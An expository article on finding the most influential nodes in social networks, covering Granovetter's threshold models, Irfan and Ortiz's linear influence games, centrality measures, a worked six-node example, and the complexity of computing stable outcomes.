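# Finding the most influential nodes in a network: threshold and linear influence models, algorithms and centrality measures

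## Background: choices that depend on neighbours' choices

Many decisions depend on what other people decide. Workers considering a strike watch how many colleagues have already committed, and somebody with a new phone installs the messaging app that friends use. Finding the most influential nodes in a network means identifying the few members who most affect what the whole group does when its members respond to one another in this way. Sociologists, economists and computer scientists have all worked on this problem, but they have not always meant the same thing by "most influential".

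In the basic model, each person is a node, and a link runs from one node to another if the first person's choice affects the second's. Each link has an influence weight, which measures the strength of the effect. Each node also has a threshold, the total influence it must receive before it adopts the behaviour. *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (Irfan and Ortiz, 2018) allows negative weights as well as positive ones, so a neighbour's choice can also discourage a person from adopting the behaviour.

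Their rule takes the total weight of the links from neighbours who have adopted, subtracts the total weight of the links from neighbours who have not, and compares the result with the person's threshold. If the result is above the threshold, the person's best response, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the others do, is to adopt. If it is below the threshold, the best response is not to adopt, and if it equals the threshold, the person is indifferent. For example, someone with a threshold of 0 and three neighbours whose links have weights 2, 1 and 1 will adopt if the first neighbour and one other have adopted (2 + 1 − 1 = 2), and is indifferent if only the first has (2 − 1 − 1 = 0).

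Much of the literature counts only the adopters. *Network Threshold Games* (2024), for example, uses non-negative weights and assumes that a person adopts once a fixed number or a fixed fraction of neighbours have. Subtracting the weight of non-adopters from the weight of adopters gives an equivalent rule. If W is the total weight on a person's incoming links and A is the weight from adopters, the difference is A − (W − A) = 2A − W, which exceeds a threshold b exactly when A exceeds (W + b)/2. A threshold of 0 on the difference therefore corresponds to a simple majority of the total weight.

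### From riots to marketing

Threshold models came into the subject from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation, using riots as his running example. Joining a riot is less risky when more people are taking part, because the chance of arrest is lower, and people differ in how much safety they need. A person's threshold is the share of the crowd they would have to see rioting before joining in.

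In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot stops at one person. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

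The same calculation works for any distribution of thresholds. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) is the share rioting at step t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process settles where F(r) = r. Granovetter tried bell-shaped distributions with a mean threshold of 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Part of this sensitivity comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, and so easier to predict.

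In the altered crowd, one more volunteer would revive the riot. With two people rioting, those with a threshold of 2 join, and the rest follow. It doesn't matter who volunteers, because everyone in the crowd gives everyone else equal weight. Granovetter also studied crowds in which people give friends more weight than strangers. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people rioting stays out if she weights them all equally. But if 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and she counts each friend twice, she in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendships could also stop a riot. When Granovetter simulated the original crowd with friends given extra weight, the most common result, for most of the combinations he tried, was a single rioter.

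When people watch different neighbours, it matters who acts first. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson studied which customers a company should approach if customers influence one another. Companies already estimated a customer's intrinsic value, the expected profit from selling to her. Domingos and Richardson added her network value, the expected profit from the people she influences, directly or through others. They used 2.8 million film ratings from a recommendation site and treated users with similar ratings as neighbours. For the film *Space Jam*, a few of the 9,585 active users had very high network values. A value of 20 means that marketing to one person brings in as much as marketing to 20 more for free. When they simulated campaigns, marketing to everyone lost money, and taking the network into account worked better than judging each customer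 separately. They had to assume how strongly people respond to an offer.

Jon Kleinberg recalled in KDnuggets (2007) that this paper and the social scientists' models had motivated the work he published with David Kempe and Éva Tardos in 2003. The three researchers stated the marketer's question precisely for several cascade models, including the linear threshold model, in which thresholds are random.

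### Stable outcomes, complements and substitutes

If all 100 people in the altered crowd were already rioting, each would see 99 others rioting. Nobody has a threshold above 99, so nobody would stop. With either one rioter or 100, every person's choice is a best response to everyone else's. Game theorists call such a state a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium; a plainer name is "stable outcome". This crowd has only these two, and if it starts out calm, it reaches only the one with a single rioter.

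A network of n people has 2ⁿ possible combinations of yes-or-no choices. Several of these may be stable, or none may be. Irfan and Ortiz base their predictions on the stable outcomes without modelling the steps that lead to them, partly because in places like the US Senate there is little record of how deals are reached.

Actions are strategic complements if a person wants to do more when a neighbour does more, and strategic substitutes if the person then wants to do less. In *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, Neary (2026) traces the terms to a 1985 article by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer.

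Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, give everyday examples of complements and substitutes. Choices are complements when a person wants a product only if more than half of her friends have it. With a book that friends lend each other, choices are substitutes, since a person can borrow a friend's copy instead of buying one. Suppose access to the book is worth 1 and buying it costs c, where c is between 0 and 1. Buying then yields 1 − c, borrowing yields 1, and going without yields 0. An outcome is stable when no two buyers are friends and every non-buyer has a friend who bought the book.

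In the threshold model, positive weights make actions complements and negative weights make them substitutes. With complements, a stable outcome always exists and is easy to find. One procedure starts with nobody adopting, lets everyone whose best response is to adopt do so, and repeats this step until nothing changes. This gives the stable outcome with the fewest adopters, and Granovetter's riot unfolds in the same way. Starting with everybody adopting and letting people drop out when that is their best response gives the stable outcome with the most adopters.

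Games of substitutes, by contrast, may have no stable outcome. This happens when three people form a triangle and each wants to do the opposite of the person on the left. If the first adopts, the second does not, so the third does, and then the first wants to stop. Neary proves that all two-action games of substitutes on a network are sure to have a stable outcome only if the network is bipartite, meaning that its members can be split into two groups with every link running between the groups. A triangle cannot be split this way, but some games on it still have stable outcomes, and the book-lending game has one on any network.

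Many real groups presumably contain both kinds of influence. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) reports that relatively few studies mix them. Irfan and Ortiz's model does, because its weights can be positive or negative.

### Four meanings of "most influential"

Someone who wants to change how a network's members behave, but can reach only a few of them, first has to decide what kind of change to aim for.

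A few people's choices may be enough to settle which stable outcome occurs. Irfan and Ortiz start from a desired stable outcome and look for the smallest set of people whose choices, once they match it, rule out every other stable outcome. Suppose the desired outcome in the altered riot crowd is that all 100 people riot. Any one person other than the instigator is such a set, because that person stays out in the only other stable outcome. A marketer instead wants to know who should adopt first to start the largest cascade. In the riot crowd, the answer to both questions is any bystander, but Irfan and Ortiz show that the answers can differ in other cases.

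Other behaviour varies in amount, such as hours of study or criminal effort, and each person's level depends on their neighbours' levels. Ballester, Calvó‐Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, look for the person whose removal changes total activity the most. This depends on the person's own Katz-Bonacich centrality, a discounted count of the walks that start at a node, and on how much the person adds to everyone else's centrality. In *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017) study a planner who changes people's incentives to act without removing anyone. The effects spread from neighbour to neighbour, so the planner needs to know whose incentives to change to affect the network most.

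### Centrality measures

Sociologists were ranking the members of networks by position alone long before anyone posed these questions. Alex Bavelas applied the idea of centrality to small groups in 1948, and thirty years later there were so many measures that Freeman (1978) set out to sort them in *Centrality in Social Networks*. He started from the hub of a star, the one position that everybody agreed was central, and asked what was special about it.

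The hub has the most links. Degree centrality counts a node's links, and Freeman took it as an index of how active a person can be in communication. The hub is also the fewest steps from everyone else. Closeness centrality divides n − 1, the number of other nodes, by the sum of a node's distances to them, so a node one step from every other node scores 1. The hub also lies on the shortest paths between the other nodes. Betweenness centrality takes each pair of other nodes, finds the share of their shortest paths that run through the node, and adds up the shares. A high betweenness score means potential control over what passes between people.

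Eigenvector centrality makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so links to high-scoring nodes count for more. This definition is circular, but it has a solution, the leading eigenvector of the matrix that records which nodes link to which. PageRank applies a similar idea to web pages, whose links run one way. Brin and Page used it in Google (*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, 1998). The textbook section *PageRank* (2008) explains it through a surfer who keeps clicking on random links but, typically one time in ten, jumps to a random page instead. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there.

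All five measures use only the pattern of links, not people's thresholds or the choices they have already made. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi, 2016) shows that the standard measures all process this pattern in the same additive way and differ only in what they count, such as neighbours, walks or shortest paths. In Granovetter's square everyone watches everyone, so all 100 people tie on each of these measures, both in the crowd that riots and in the crowd that does not. This is an extreme case, and position often matters a good deal. Bloch and colleagues give the example of the Medici, whose rise betweenness helps to explain.

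### A six-node example

A network small enough to work through by hand makes these ideas easier to compare. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a single link joins node 3 to node 4. Every link runs both ways. The network could represent two groups of three mutual friends, with one friendship between the groups. We call nodes 3 and 4 the bridge nodes and the other four the outer nodes.

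| Node | Neighbours | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 2 |

The network contains triangles, so it is not bipartite, and a game of substitutes on it may have no stable outcome. It is also very symmetric, since swapping nodes 1 and 2 or exchanging the two triangles leaves it unchanged. A measure that uses only the pattern of links must therefore score the four outer nodes equally, and likewise the two bridge nodes. Any finer distinction has to come from weights, thresholds, or looking at sets of nodes instead of single ones.

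## Sets of people whose choices settle everyone else's

In a network where people react to one another, knowing what a few of them choose can be enough to work out what everyone else will do. Irfan and Ortiz (2011) based a definition of influence on this idea in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Influence in Networks*, and they expanded it in the longer paper that supplied the threshold rule above. They define influence as a property of a set of people, relative to an outcome that somebody wants.

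### The linear influence game

Each of n players chooses +1 (adopt the behaviour) or −1 (do not adopt it). Let xᵢ be player i's action, wⱼᵢ the influence weight of player j on player i, and bᵢ player i's threshold. The influence on player i is the weighted sum of the other players' actions, minus the threshold:

fᵢ = Σ wⱼᵢxⱼ − bᵢ, summing over every j other than i.

Player i's payoff is the action times the influence, uᵢ = xᵢfᵢ. The payoff is fᵢ for adopting and −fᵢ for not adopting, which gives the threshold rule described earlier. *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (2016) gives the condition for a stable outcome as xᵢfᵢ ≥ 0 for every player, since a player with a negative payoff could make it positive by switching.

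The game is linear because fᵢ is a linear function of the other players' actions. Irfan and Ortiz also define a general version, in which the others' actions can affect a player in any way. The linear version needs only one weight per link and one threshold per player, but no weights and threshold can describe a person who wants to join in only when exactly one of her two friends does.

A link can have a different weight in each direction. Suppose Ann wants to match Ben (weight 1) and Ben wants to do the opposite of Ann (weight −1), both with a threshold of 0. Whatever they choose, one of them will want to switch, so the pair has no stable outcome.

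### What makes a set most influential

The definition starts from a goal, which determines a desired stable outcome. A group of players qualifies if no other stable outcome has every member acting as they do in the desired one. Anyone who knows that the group will act this way, and that the result will be stable, then knows what everybody will do. The whole population always qualifies, so the definition also needs a preference among qualifying groups. The usual preference is for the smallest group, which Irfan and Ortiz compare to the "minimal critical coalitions" in Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther's work on shared risks.

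In symbols, let NE be the set of all stable outcomes. A goal function g(x, S) scores each outcome x when the chosen set is S, and a set-preference function h(S) scores the sets themselves. For each S, let X\*(S) contain the outcomes in NE with the highest value of g(x, S). A set is most influential if it has the highest h(S) among all sets S for which

|{x ∈ NE : x agrees with some x\* ∈ X\*(S) on the action of everyone in S}| = 1,

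where the vertical bars count the outcomes in the curly brackets.

A planner who wants one specific outcome can set g to 1 for that outcome and 0 for all others. One who wants as many adopters as possible can set g to the sum of the actions, Σxᵢ. Setting h(S) = −|S| favours small sets. The function h can also give people different weights. For instance, if some people are harder to persuade than others, setting h(S) to the negative of the total effort needed to persuade S selects the set that takes the least effort among those that pass.

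The goal must single out one outcome. If two stable outcomes tie for the top score whatever S is, both are desired. Each agrees with itself, so the number of stable outcomes that agree with a desired one is at least 2 for every set S, even the whole population. The planner must then choose between the two outcomes before looking for a set.

### The two triangles

Suppose every link in the six-node example has a weight of 1 in both directions and every node has a threshold of 0. Each node's best choice is then to match the majority of its neighbours, and both choices are equally good if the neighbours split evenly.

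In any stable outcome, all three nodes of a triangle play the same action. Suppose that node 1 plays +1 and node 2 plays −1. Node 1's neighbours are 2 and 3, so +1 is a best response only if node 3 plays +1. Node 2's neighbours are 1 and 3, so −1 is a best response only if node 3 plays −1. Node 3 cannot play both, so nodes 1 and 2 must match. Together they outweigh node 4, so node 3 matches them as well. The same argument applies to nodes 4, 5 and 6. There are therefore four stable outcomes, since each triangle can be at +1 or −1 regardless of the other.

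Suppose the goal is for everyone to play +1. Fixing one node at +1 makes the rest of its triangle play +1 but leaves the other triangle undetermined. Fixing a whole triangle, such as {1, 2, 3}, still leaves two stable outcomes. With one node from each triangle fixed at +1, only the desired outcome remains. All nine such pairs, including {1, 6}, are most influential sets.

Irfan and Ortiz illustrate their definition with a six-node network that has the same weights and thresholds, and report the same results for the same sets. The set {1, 2, 3} fails, while {1, 6} and {3, 4} pass. They point out that nodes 1 and 6 qualify despite being at the fringes of the network. In the two triangles, the bridge nodes 3 and 4 have the most links and are the only nodes with a betweenness above zero, yet as a pair they do no better than {1, 6}, because the only requirement is a member in each triangle.

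Negative weights can make full adoption impossible. Suppose nodes 3 and 4 are rivals, with a weight of −3 in both directions. Each now does the opposite of the other whatever its friends do, so "all +1" is no longer stable and no set can be most influential for it. Nodes 1 and 2 still match each other, as do 5 and 6, but either pair can now differ from its bridge node, which gives eight stable outcomes. At most five nodes can adopt, and two outcomes reach that number, so the planner has to choose between them. If the choice is "everyone except node 4", one most influential set is {1, 4, 5}, with node 4 playing −1 to guarantee that node 3 adopts.

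### Willing and held nodes

In the original example, with no rivalry, {1, 6} passes because the test considers only stable outcomes, in which nodes 1 and 6 are playing best responses like everyone else. Suppose instead that everyone starts at −1 and we force nodes 1 and 6 to play +1. Node 2 now has one neighbour at +1 and one at −1, so it is indifferent. Node 3 has one neighbour at +1 and two at −1, so it stays at −1. In the other triangle, node 5 is in the same position as node 2, and node 4 in the same position as node 3. If indifferent nodes don't move, no other node switches. Nodes 1 and 6 are left with payoffs of −2, and each could get 2 by switching back.

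The definition requires the choices of nodes 1 and 6 to be best responses once everyone has settled, whereas this experiment holds both nodes to their actions whatever their neighbours do. Holding is the more demanding test. If the other nodes can settle in only one way when the chosen nodes are held, then at most one stable outcome is consistent with the chosen nodes' choices. The reverse is not true, because the other nodes may also settle in a way that leaves held nodes preferring to switch, as happens with nodes 1 and 6.

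The table compares the two tests for several sets. In the last two columns, the nodes outside the set start at −1 and respond to their neighbours.

| Nodes at +1 | Stable outcomes left if willing | Final number at +1 if held, indifferent nodes stay | Final number at +1 if held, indifferent nodes adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| {1, 6} | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| {3, 4} | 1 | 2 | 6 |
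| {3, 5} | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| {1, 3, 5} | 1 | 6 | 6 |

If indifferent nodes stay at −1, holding two nodes at +1 is never enough to bring every node to +1, but holding three can be. When nodes 1, 3 and 5 are held, node 2 has two neighbours at +1 and adopts +1. Node 4 has two of its three neighbours at +1 and adopts it, and then node 6 does too. Once every node is at +1, the three held nodes would choose +1 anyway, so they no longer need to be held.

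The result depends heavily on how indifferent nodes choose. In *Optimal targeting in super-modular games*, Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020) study games of complements and look for the smallest set of players that, when forced to adopt, leads everyone else to adopt. Their players move one at a time in random order, and an indifferent player picks an action at random. Under this rule, holding {1, 6} at +1 is enough. Sooner or later node 2 picks +1 and node 3 moves before node 2 switches back. Node 3 then has two neighbours at +1 and adopts, which gives node 2 a reason to stay at +1. The other triangle follows in the same way, and once all six nodes are at +1, none of them wants to switch.

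A small change in thresholds has a similar effect. If every threshold is ½ instead of 0, nodes with evenly split neighbours strictly prefer −1, and bringing everyone to +1 requires holding three nodes. If every threshold is −½, those nodes strictly prefer +1, and holding two is enough. Both cases have the same four stable outcomes and the same nine most influential pairs, so a planner could not tell from the stable outcomes alone how many nodes to hold.

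The gap between the two tests also appears in a much larger network. Irfan and Ortiz estimated a linear influence game from votes in the US Senate of 2007 to 2009 and looked for small groups that could end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes. They relaxed the definition so that a group's choices could leave many stable outcomes, as long as each had at least 60 yes votes and the support of most Democrats. Three senators were enough, for example Brown of Ohio, Roberts of Kansas and Graham of South Carolina. The researchers then held senators at yes while the others started at no and responded. No group of three or fewer produced 60 votes. Among groups of four, 1,189 did, but in 536 of these at least one held senator would have preferred to vote no.

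Irfan and Ortiz take the 536 cases as a sign that their approach captures something the step-by-step one misses. The failure of every held trio deserves as much attention. If Brown, Roberts and Graham all vote yes and the Senate settles in a stable outcome, the bill has the 60 votes it needs. But a party leader who only forces those three to vote yes may not get the rest of the votes.

Which test applies depends on how the chosen people come to act. The willing reading suits prediction. If we know how two members of a court intend to vote, and expect every judge to end up content with their own vote, we can rule out the stable outcomes in which those two vote differently. The willing reading also suits an agreement that people join only if they expect to be happy with the result. Held nodes are the better model for a company that gives its product away, which is Como and colleagues' example,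 or for an employer who orders two teams to switch software. A public pledge could fit either model. With everyone else at −1, node 1 gains 4 by breaking its pledge, so the pledge holds only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 4.

*Causal Strategic Inference in Social and Economic Networks* (Irfan, 2013) presents the approach as a game-theoretic counterpart of causal inference. Causal inference distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Holding a node to a choice is like setting a value, whereas a node that chooses willingly is like an observed value because its usual influences still drive its choice. The formula for the "most influential" set describes what an observer could conclude, although the name suggests an intervention.

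### Leaving out the dynamics

Irfan and Ortiz's first reason for not modelling the steps to a stable outcome is that records of those steps are scarce. Their example is the Budget Control Act, which the Senate passed by 74 votes to 26 on 2 August 2011 after a debt-ceiling crisis. Despite intense media coverage of the crisis, they doubt that anyone could accurately describe how the deal came about. Even with a record of every conversation, turning it into a mathematical process would be extremely hard.

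They also object to two common assumptions of cascade models. Most of these models assume that people who adopt a behaviour never go back. That may be reasonable for buying a film ticket, but people who give up smoking often start again. Most also rule out negative influence, although a senator may well vote against something because a member of the other party supports it. If weights can be negative and people can change their minds, a step-by-step process may cycle without ever settling.

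Their third complaint is that the people chosen to start a cascade may end up "unhappy", like the held senators in the 536 cases. Looking directly at stable outcomes avoids this. It also includes outcomes that a process would not reach if it started from the wrong place, such as the full riot in Granovetter's altered crowd.

One objection is that a group may never reach a stable outcome, and Irfan and Ortiz concede in a footnote that best responses may not lead to one. This can happen even when there is only one stable outcome. For example, suppose Carol and Dan join Ann and Ben. Carol and Dan each want to match the other, with weights of 1 and thresholds of 0. Carol also influences Ann with a weight of 2, and Ann's threshold is now −2, so the influence on Ann is Ben's action plus twice Carol's action plus 2. If Carol adopts, Ann does too, and otherwise Ann matches Ben as before. The only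 stable outcome is for everyone except Ben to adopt. The most influential set is therefore formally empty, because no one's choice is needed to distinguish that outcome from others. But if Carol and Dan start at −1, neither has a reason to change, and Ann and Ben keep reacting to each other forever.

This cannot happen if all weights are positive. *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021) proves that in two-action games of complements the set of stable outcomes is globally stable, meaning that best responses lead to it from any starting point. Irfan and Ortiz show that symmetric weights, even negative ones, also make the switching stop if players move one at a time, because each switch that benefits a player raises a single number for the whole network. In the original six-node example, this number is the count of links whose two ends agree minus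 the count of those whose ends differ.

Irfan and Ortiz are most interested in networks where some weights are negative and two people can influence each other unequally. Their model of the Supreme Court has both features, and the two weights between Justices Scalia and Thomas are about 0.43 and 0.29. Mixing positive and negative influences is their best argument for avoiding step-by-step models, but it also makes it uncertain that a group will settle at all. The Senate simulations offer some reassurance, since they never cycled despite the negative weights.

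Even a group that is sure to settle may not settle on the outcome the planner wants. Irfan and Ortiz write of leading or "tipping" a system to a desired outcome. In the six-node example, suppose nodes 1 and 6 switch to +1 while every other node is at −1. If they are then free to respond, both switch straight back to −1, and the network ends up in the stable outcome with no adopters.

*Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) handles this uncertainty by considering the least and most favourable ways a group might settle. In games of complements, the least favourable rule always selects the smallest stable outcome and the most favourable rule the largest. If nodes 1 and 6 are willing to play +1, only one stable outcome is left, so both rules select it. If nobody's choice is certain, they select "all −1" and "all +1" respectively.

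## Computing stable outcomes and the most influential set

To find a most influential set, a planner has to know which outcomes are stable. Checking one outcome is quick, since it takes one comparison per node, but a large network has too many outcomes to check them all. The six-node example has 64, while a network of 100 nodes has 2¹⁰⁰. A computer checking a billion of those per second would need about 40 trillion years, so a usable method has to skip almost all of them.

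### Special cases

If no weight is negative, repeated best responses starting from all −1 lead to the stable outcome with the fewest adopters, and starting from all +1 they lead to the one with the most. Each run ends within n rounds because no node switches more than once. Irfan and Ortiz note that if both runs end at the same outcome, it is the only stable one. Otherwise, every other stable outcome lies between the two end points. In the six-node example, the runs stop immediately at all −1 and all +1, and the two outcomes in which the triangles differ lie between them.

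If the two weights on each link are equal, every beneficial switch raises the same network-wide number, so a stable outcome exists even when some weights are negative. This number is the potential function:

Φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − Σ bᵢxᵢ,

where the first sum takes each linked pair once. When node i switches from −1 to +1, Φ changes by 2fᵢ, which is also the change in the node's own payoff. There are finitely many outcomes, so Φ cannot keep rising forever.

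In the six-node example, Φ lies between −7 and 7 and each beneficial switch raises it by at least 2, so no run takes more than seven switches. When weights differ greatly in size, a run can take a huge number of switches that each raise Φ only slightly. Even with all thresholds at 0, finding a stable outcome in a game with symmetric weights of either sign is PLS-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of finding a local maximum through easily checked improvements. No known method is always fast.

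Irfan and Ortiz found another class of games with a potential function. Suppose each person influences everyone else with the same weight, though the weight may differ from person to person. If the weights are all positive or all negative, a stable outcome exists. This includes a crowd in which everyone would rather be in the minority. They suspect that finding a stable outcome is PLS-complete here too, but did not prove it.

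On trees, which are networks without cycles, a fast method either finds a stable outcome or proves that none exists, whatever the signs of the weights. It takes time proportional to nd, where d is the largest number of neighbours any node has. One node is chosen as the root. In the downstream pass, messages travel from the ends of the tree towards the root. Each node i sends the next node, j, a table with one entry for each of the four pairs of actions (xᵢ, xⱼ). An entry is 1 if xᵢ can be a best response when j plays xⱼ, with every node behind i also playing a best response, and 0 otherwise.

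To fill in an entry, the algorithm uses the tables that node i has received. If a neighbour behind i has no possible action when i plays xᵢ, the entry is 0. If the neighbour has only one possible action, the algorithm uses it. If both actions are possible, it uses the one that does more to make xᵢ a best response. It then checks whether xᵢ is a best response to these actions and xⱼ. Because it picks each neighbour's action separately, the work grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. TreeNash, the algorithm that Irfan and Ortiz modified, can take time that grows exponentially with that number.

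If neither of the root's actions passes this check, the game has no stable outcome. If one does, the upstream pass assigns it to the root and assigns the root's neighbours actions that support it. The pass then does the same for the nodes behind each neighbour, working outward through the tree.

For example, removing the links 1–2 and 5–6 from the six-node network leaves a tree. All thresholds stay at 0 and all weights at 1, except that node 4 influences node 3 with a weight of 3 and node 3 influences node 4 with a weight of −3. Node 4 is the root. Nodes 1 and 2 always match node 3, so together they push it towards its own action with a strength of 2. Node 4 pushes node 3 towards node 4's action with a strength of 3, so node 3's table allows only x₃ = x₄. Nodes 5 and 6 push node 4 towards its own action with a strength of 2, but node 3 pushes it towards the opposite action with a strength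 of 3. Neither action works for node 4, so there is no stable outcome. The algorithm needs five tables to establish this.

### Hardness results

Deciding whether a linear influence game has a stable outcome is NP-complete in general. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would lead to fast algorithms for all of them.

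Irfan and Ortiz prove this by turning 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a game. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks for a true or false value for each variable that makes every clause hold. The game has one node for each clause and one for each variable. A clause node adopts if its clause holds. Otherwise, it influences its variable nodes towards values that would satisfy the clause. An unsatisfied clause therefore always leaves some node that would gain by switching, so the game has a stable outcome exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

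Every link in this game joins a clause to a variable, so the network is bipartite. Neary's guarantee for games of substitutes on bipartite networks does not extend to games that mix positive and negative weights.

Deciding whether some stable outcome has at least k adopters is also NP-complete. A planner who wants as many adopters as possible may therefore struggle to identify the desired outcome, even before looking for people who could bring it about.

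Suppose the planner wants everyone to adopt and has a candidate set of nodes. Checking that exactly one stable outcome has every member of the set adopting is co-NP-complete. Showing two such outcomes proves that the set fails, but there may be no short proof that it passes, and the planner may have to rule out a huge number of alternatives.

Counting stable outcomes is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even on a star, where the tree method finds one stable outcome almost immediately. The proof uses the counting version of the knapsack problem, in which we are given items with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, and count the selections that fit in a sack with capacity W.

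The argument is simplest with the threshold rule that counts only adopters. Each item becomes an outer node of the star:

- The hub influences every outer node with a weight of 1, and each outer node has a threshold of 1. If the hub adopts, every outer node is indifferent.
- The outer node for item i influences the hub with a weight of −aᵢ, and the hub's threshold is −W. The hub is willing to adopt as long as the adopting items weigh no more than W in total.

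The hub adopts in every stable outcome. If it did not, no outer node would adopt either, the influence on the hub would be 0, and the hub would switch to adopting because 0 is above −W. Each stable outcome therefore corresponds to one selection that fits in the sack. With items of weight 2, 3 and 4 and a capacity of 5, the selections that fit are the empty one, each item alone, and the first two together, so the game has five stable outcomes.

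This result depends on weights describing a game compactly. If a game on a tree is instead described by listing a payoff for every combination of neighbours' actions, counting its stable outcomes takes time polynomial in the length of the description. But for the hub of a star, that list is exponentially long in the number of neighbours.

Irfan and Ortiz leave open whether a fast randomised method could estimate the number of stable outcomes to within a small percentage. On arbitrary networks, such a method would have to distinguish zero stable outcomes from one, which would solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any exist. Restricted networks such as stars look more promising. The count also matters for estimating a game from observed choices. *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* notes that the difficulty of counting makes the likelihood of the data NP-hard to compute.

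### Polymatrix games

Other researchers have studied the same problems in polymatrix games, where each player plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour, must use the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Irfan and Ortiz proved that any linear influence game can be rewritten as a two-action polymatrix game with the same stable outcomes, and vice versa.

To turn a linear influence game into a polymatrix game, divide each threshold equally among the other players. Player i then receives xᵢwⱼᵢxⱼ − xᵢbᵢ/(n − 1) from the game with player j. In the other direction, let α(xⱼ, xᵢ) be player i's payoff from the game with j. The weight and threshold are

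wⱼᵢ = ¼[α(1, 1) − α(−1, 1) − α(1, −1) + α(−1, −1)],

bᵢ = −¼ Σ [α(1, 1) + α(−1, 1) − α(1, −1) − α(−1, −1)],

where the sum runs over all the other players.

Suppose two friends each get 3 if they both use app A, 1 if they both use app B, and 0 if they use different apps. If A is +1 and B is −1, the weight is 1 and each friend adds −½ to a person's threshold. A person with four such friends has a threshold of −2. If one friend uses A and three use B, the weighted sum of their actions is also −2, so the person is indifferent. The original payoffs give the same result, since the person gets 3 from either app.

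The equivalence makes later work on polymatrix games relevant to finding influential sets. Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, asked whether a stable outcome exists in which certain players make given choices. Their two-action games correspond to linear influence games with non-negative weights. In these games, one can quickly determine whether everyone in a group can adopt together by finding the stable outcome with the most adopters and checking whether it includes the whole group. Deciding whether some people can adopt while certain others do not is NP-complete.

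A most influential set must rule out mixed outcomes of this kind. In the six-node example, {1} fails because node 1 can adopt while node 4 does not. When every weight is non-negative, adoptions are complements and a stable outcome is easy to find, but checking whether a set is influential remains hard, because adding one node can turn any mixed question into such a check. The extra node adopts if anyone who is supposed to hold out adopts, and it then makes everyone else adopt. If it does not adopt, the original game is unchanged. The answer to the mixed question is therefore no exactly when full adoption is the only stable outcome in which everyone who is supposed to adopt does.

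The difficulty also depends on the planner's goal. In *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) studied games in which each pair of neighbours wants to match. In these games, it is easy to find the stable outcome with the most adopters and, if the game has a potential function, an outcome that maximises it. Finding the stable outcome with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even if there are only two types of player, one preferring that everybody adopts and the other that nobody does, except in the extreme case where each type gets nothing from matching on the action it likes less.

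John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise, even when the game has no stable outcome. For example, if Ann wants to match Ben and Ben wants to differ from Ann, both can toss a coin. But these equilibria are also hard to compute. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gave a fast algorithm for finding approximate equilibria of two-action polymatrix games, in which no player can gain more than 0.191 by changing strategy when payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Earlier work had proved that reducing this possible gain below about 0.088 is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast method of finding it. The cases between these two bounds remain open.

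Equilibria are only somewhat easier to compute on simple networks. A version of the hardness result, for gains of up to 0.05, holds even on bipartite networks where nobody has more than three neighbours, and *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) relies on it. Exact mixed equilibria of two-action games can be computed in polynomial time on a path, but *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) left open the question of two-action games on trees. In any case, a mixed equilibrium would be of limited use to a planner looking for a most influential set, because it gives the probability that each person adopts, and the definition requires one definite outcome.

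### Searching for every stable outcome

The hardness results concern the worst case, and many games are manageable. Irfan and Ortiz use a backtracking search to find all the stable outcomes of a game. The search assigns actions to nodes one at a time and abandons a partial assignment as soon as it can show that no stable outcome contains it.

The order of the nodes matters, because finding a contradiction earlier saves more work. The search starts with the node that influences the most others. At each later step, it picks the node with the strongest influence on any node it has already assigned, since that node's action is the most likely to expose a contradiction.

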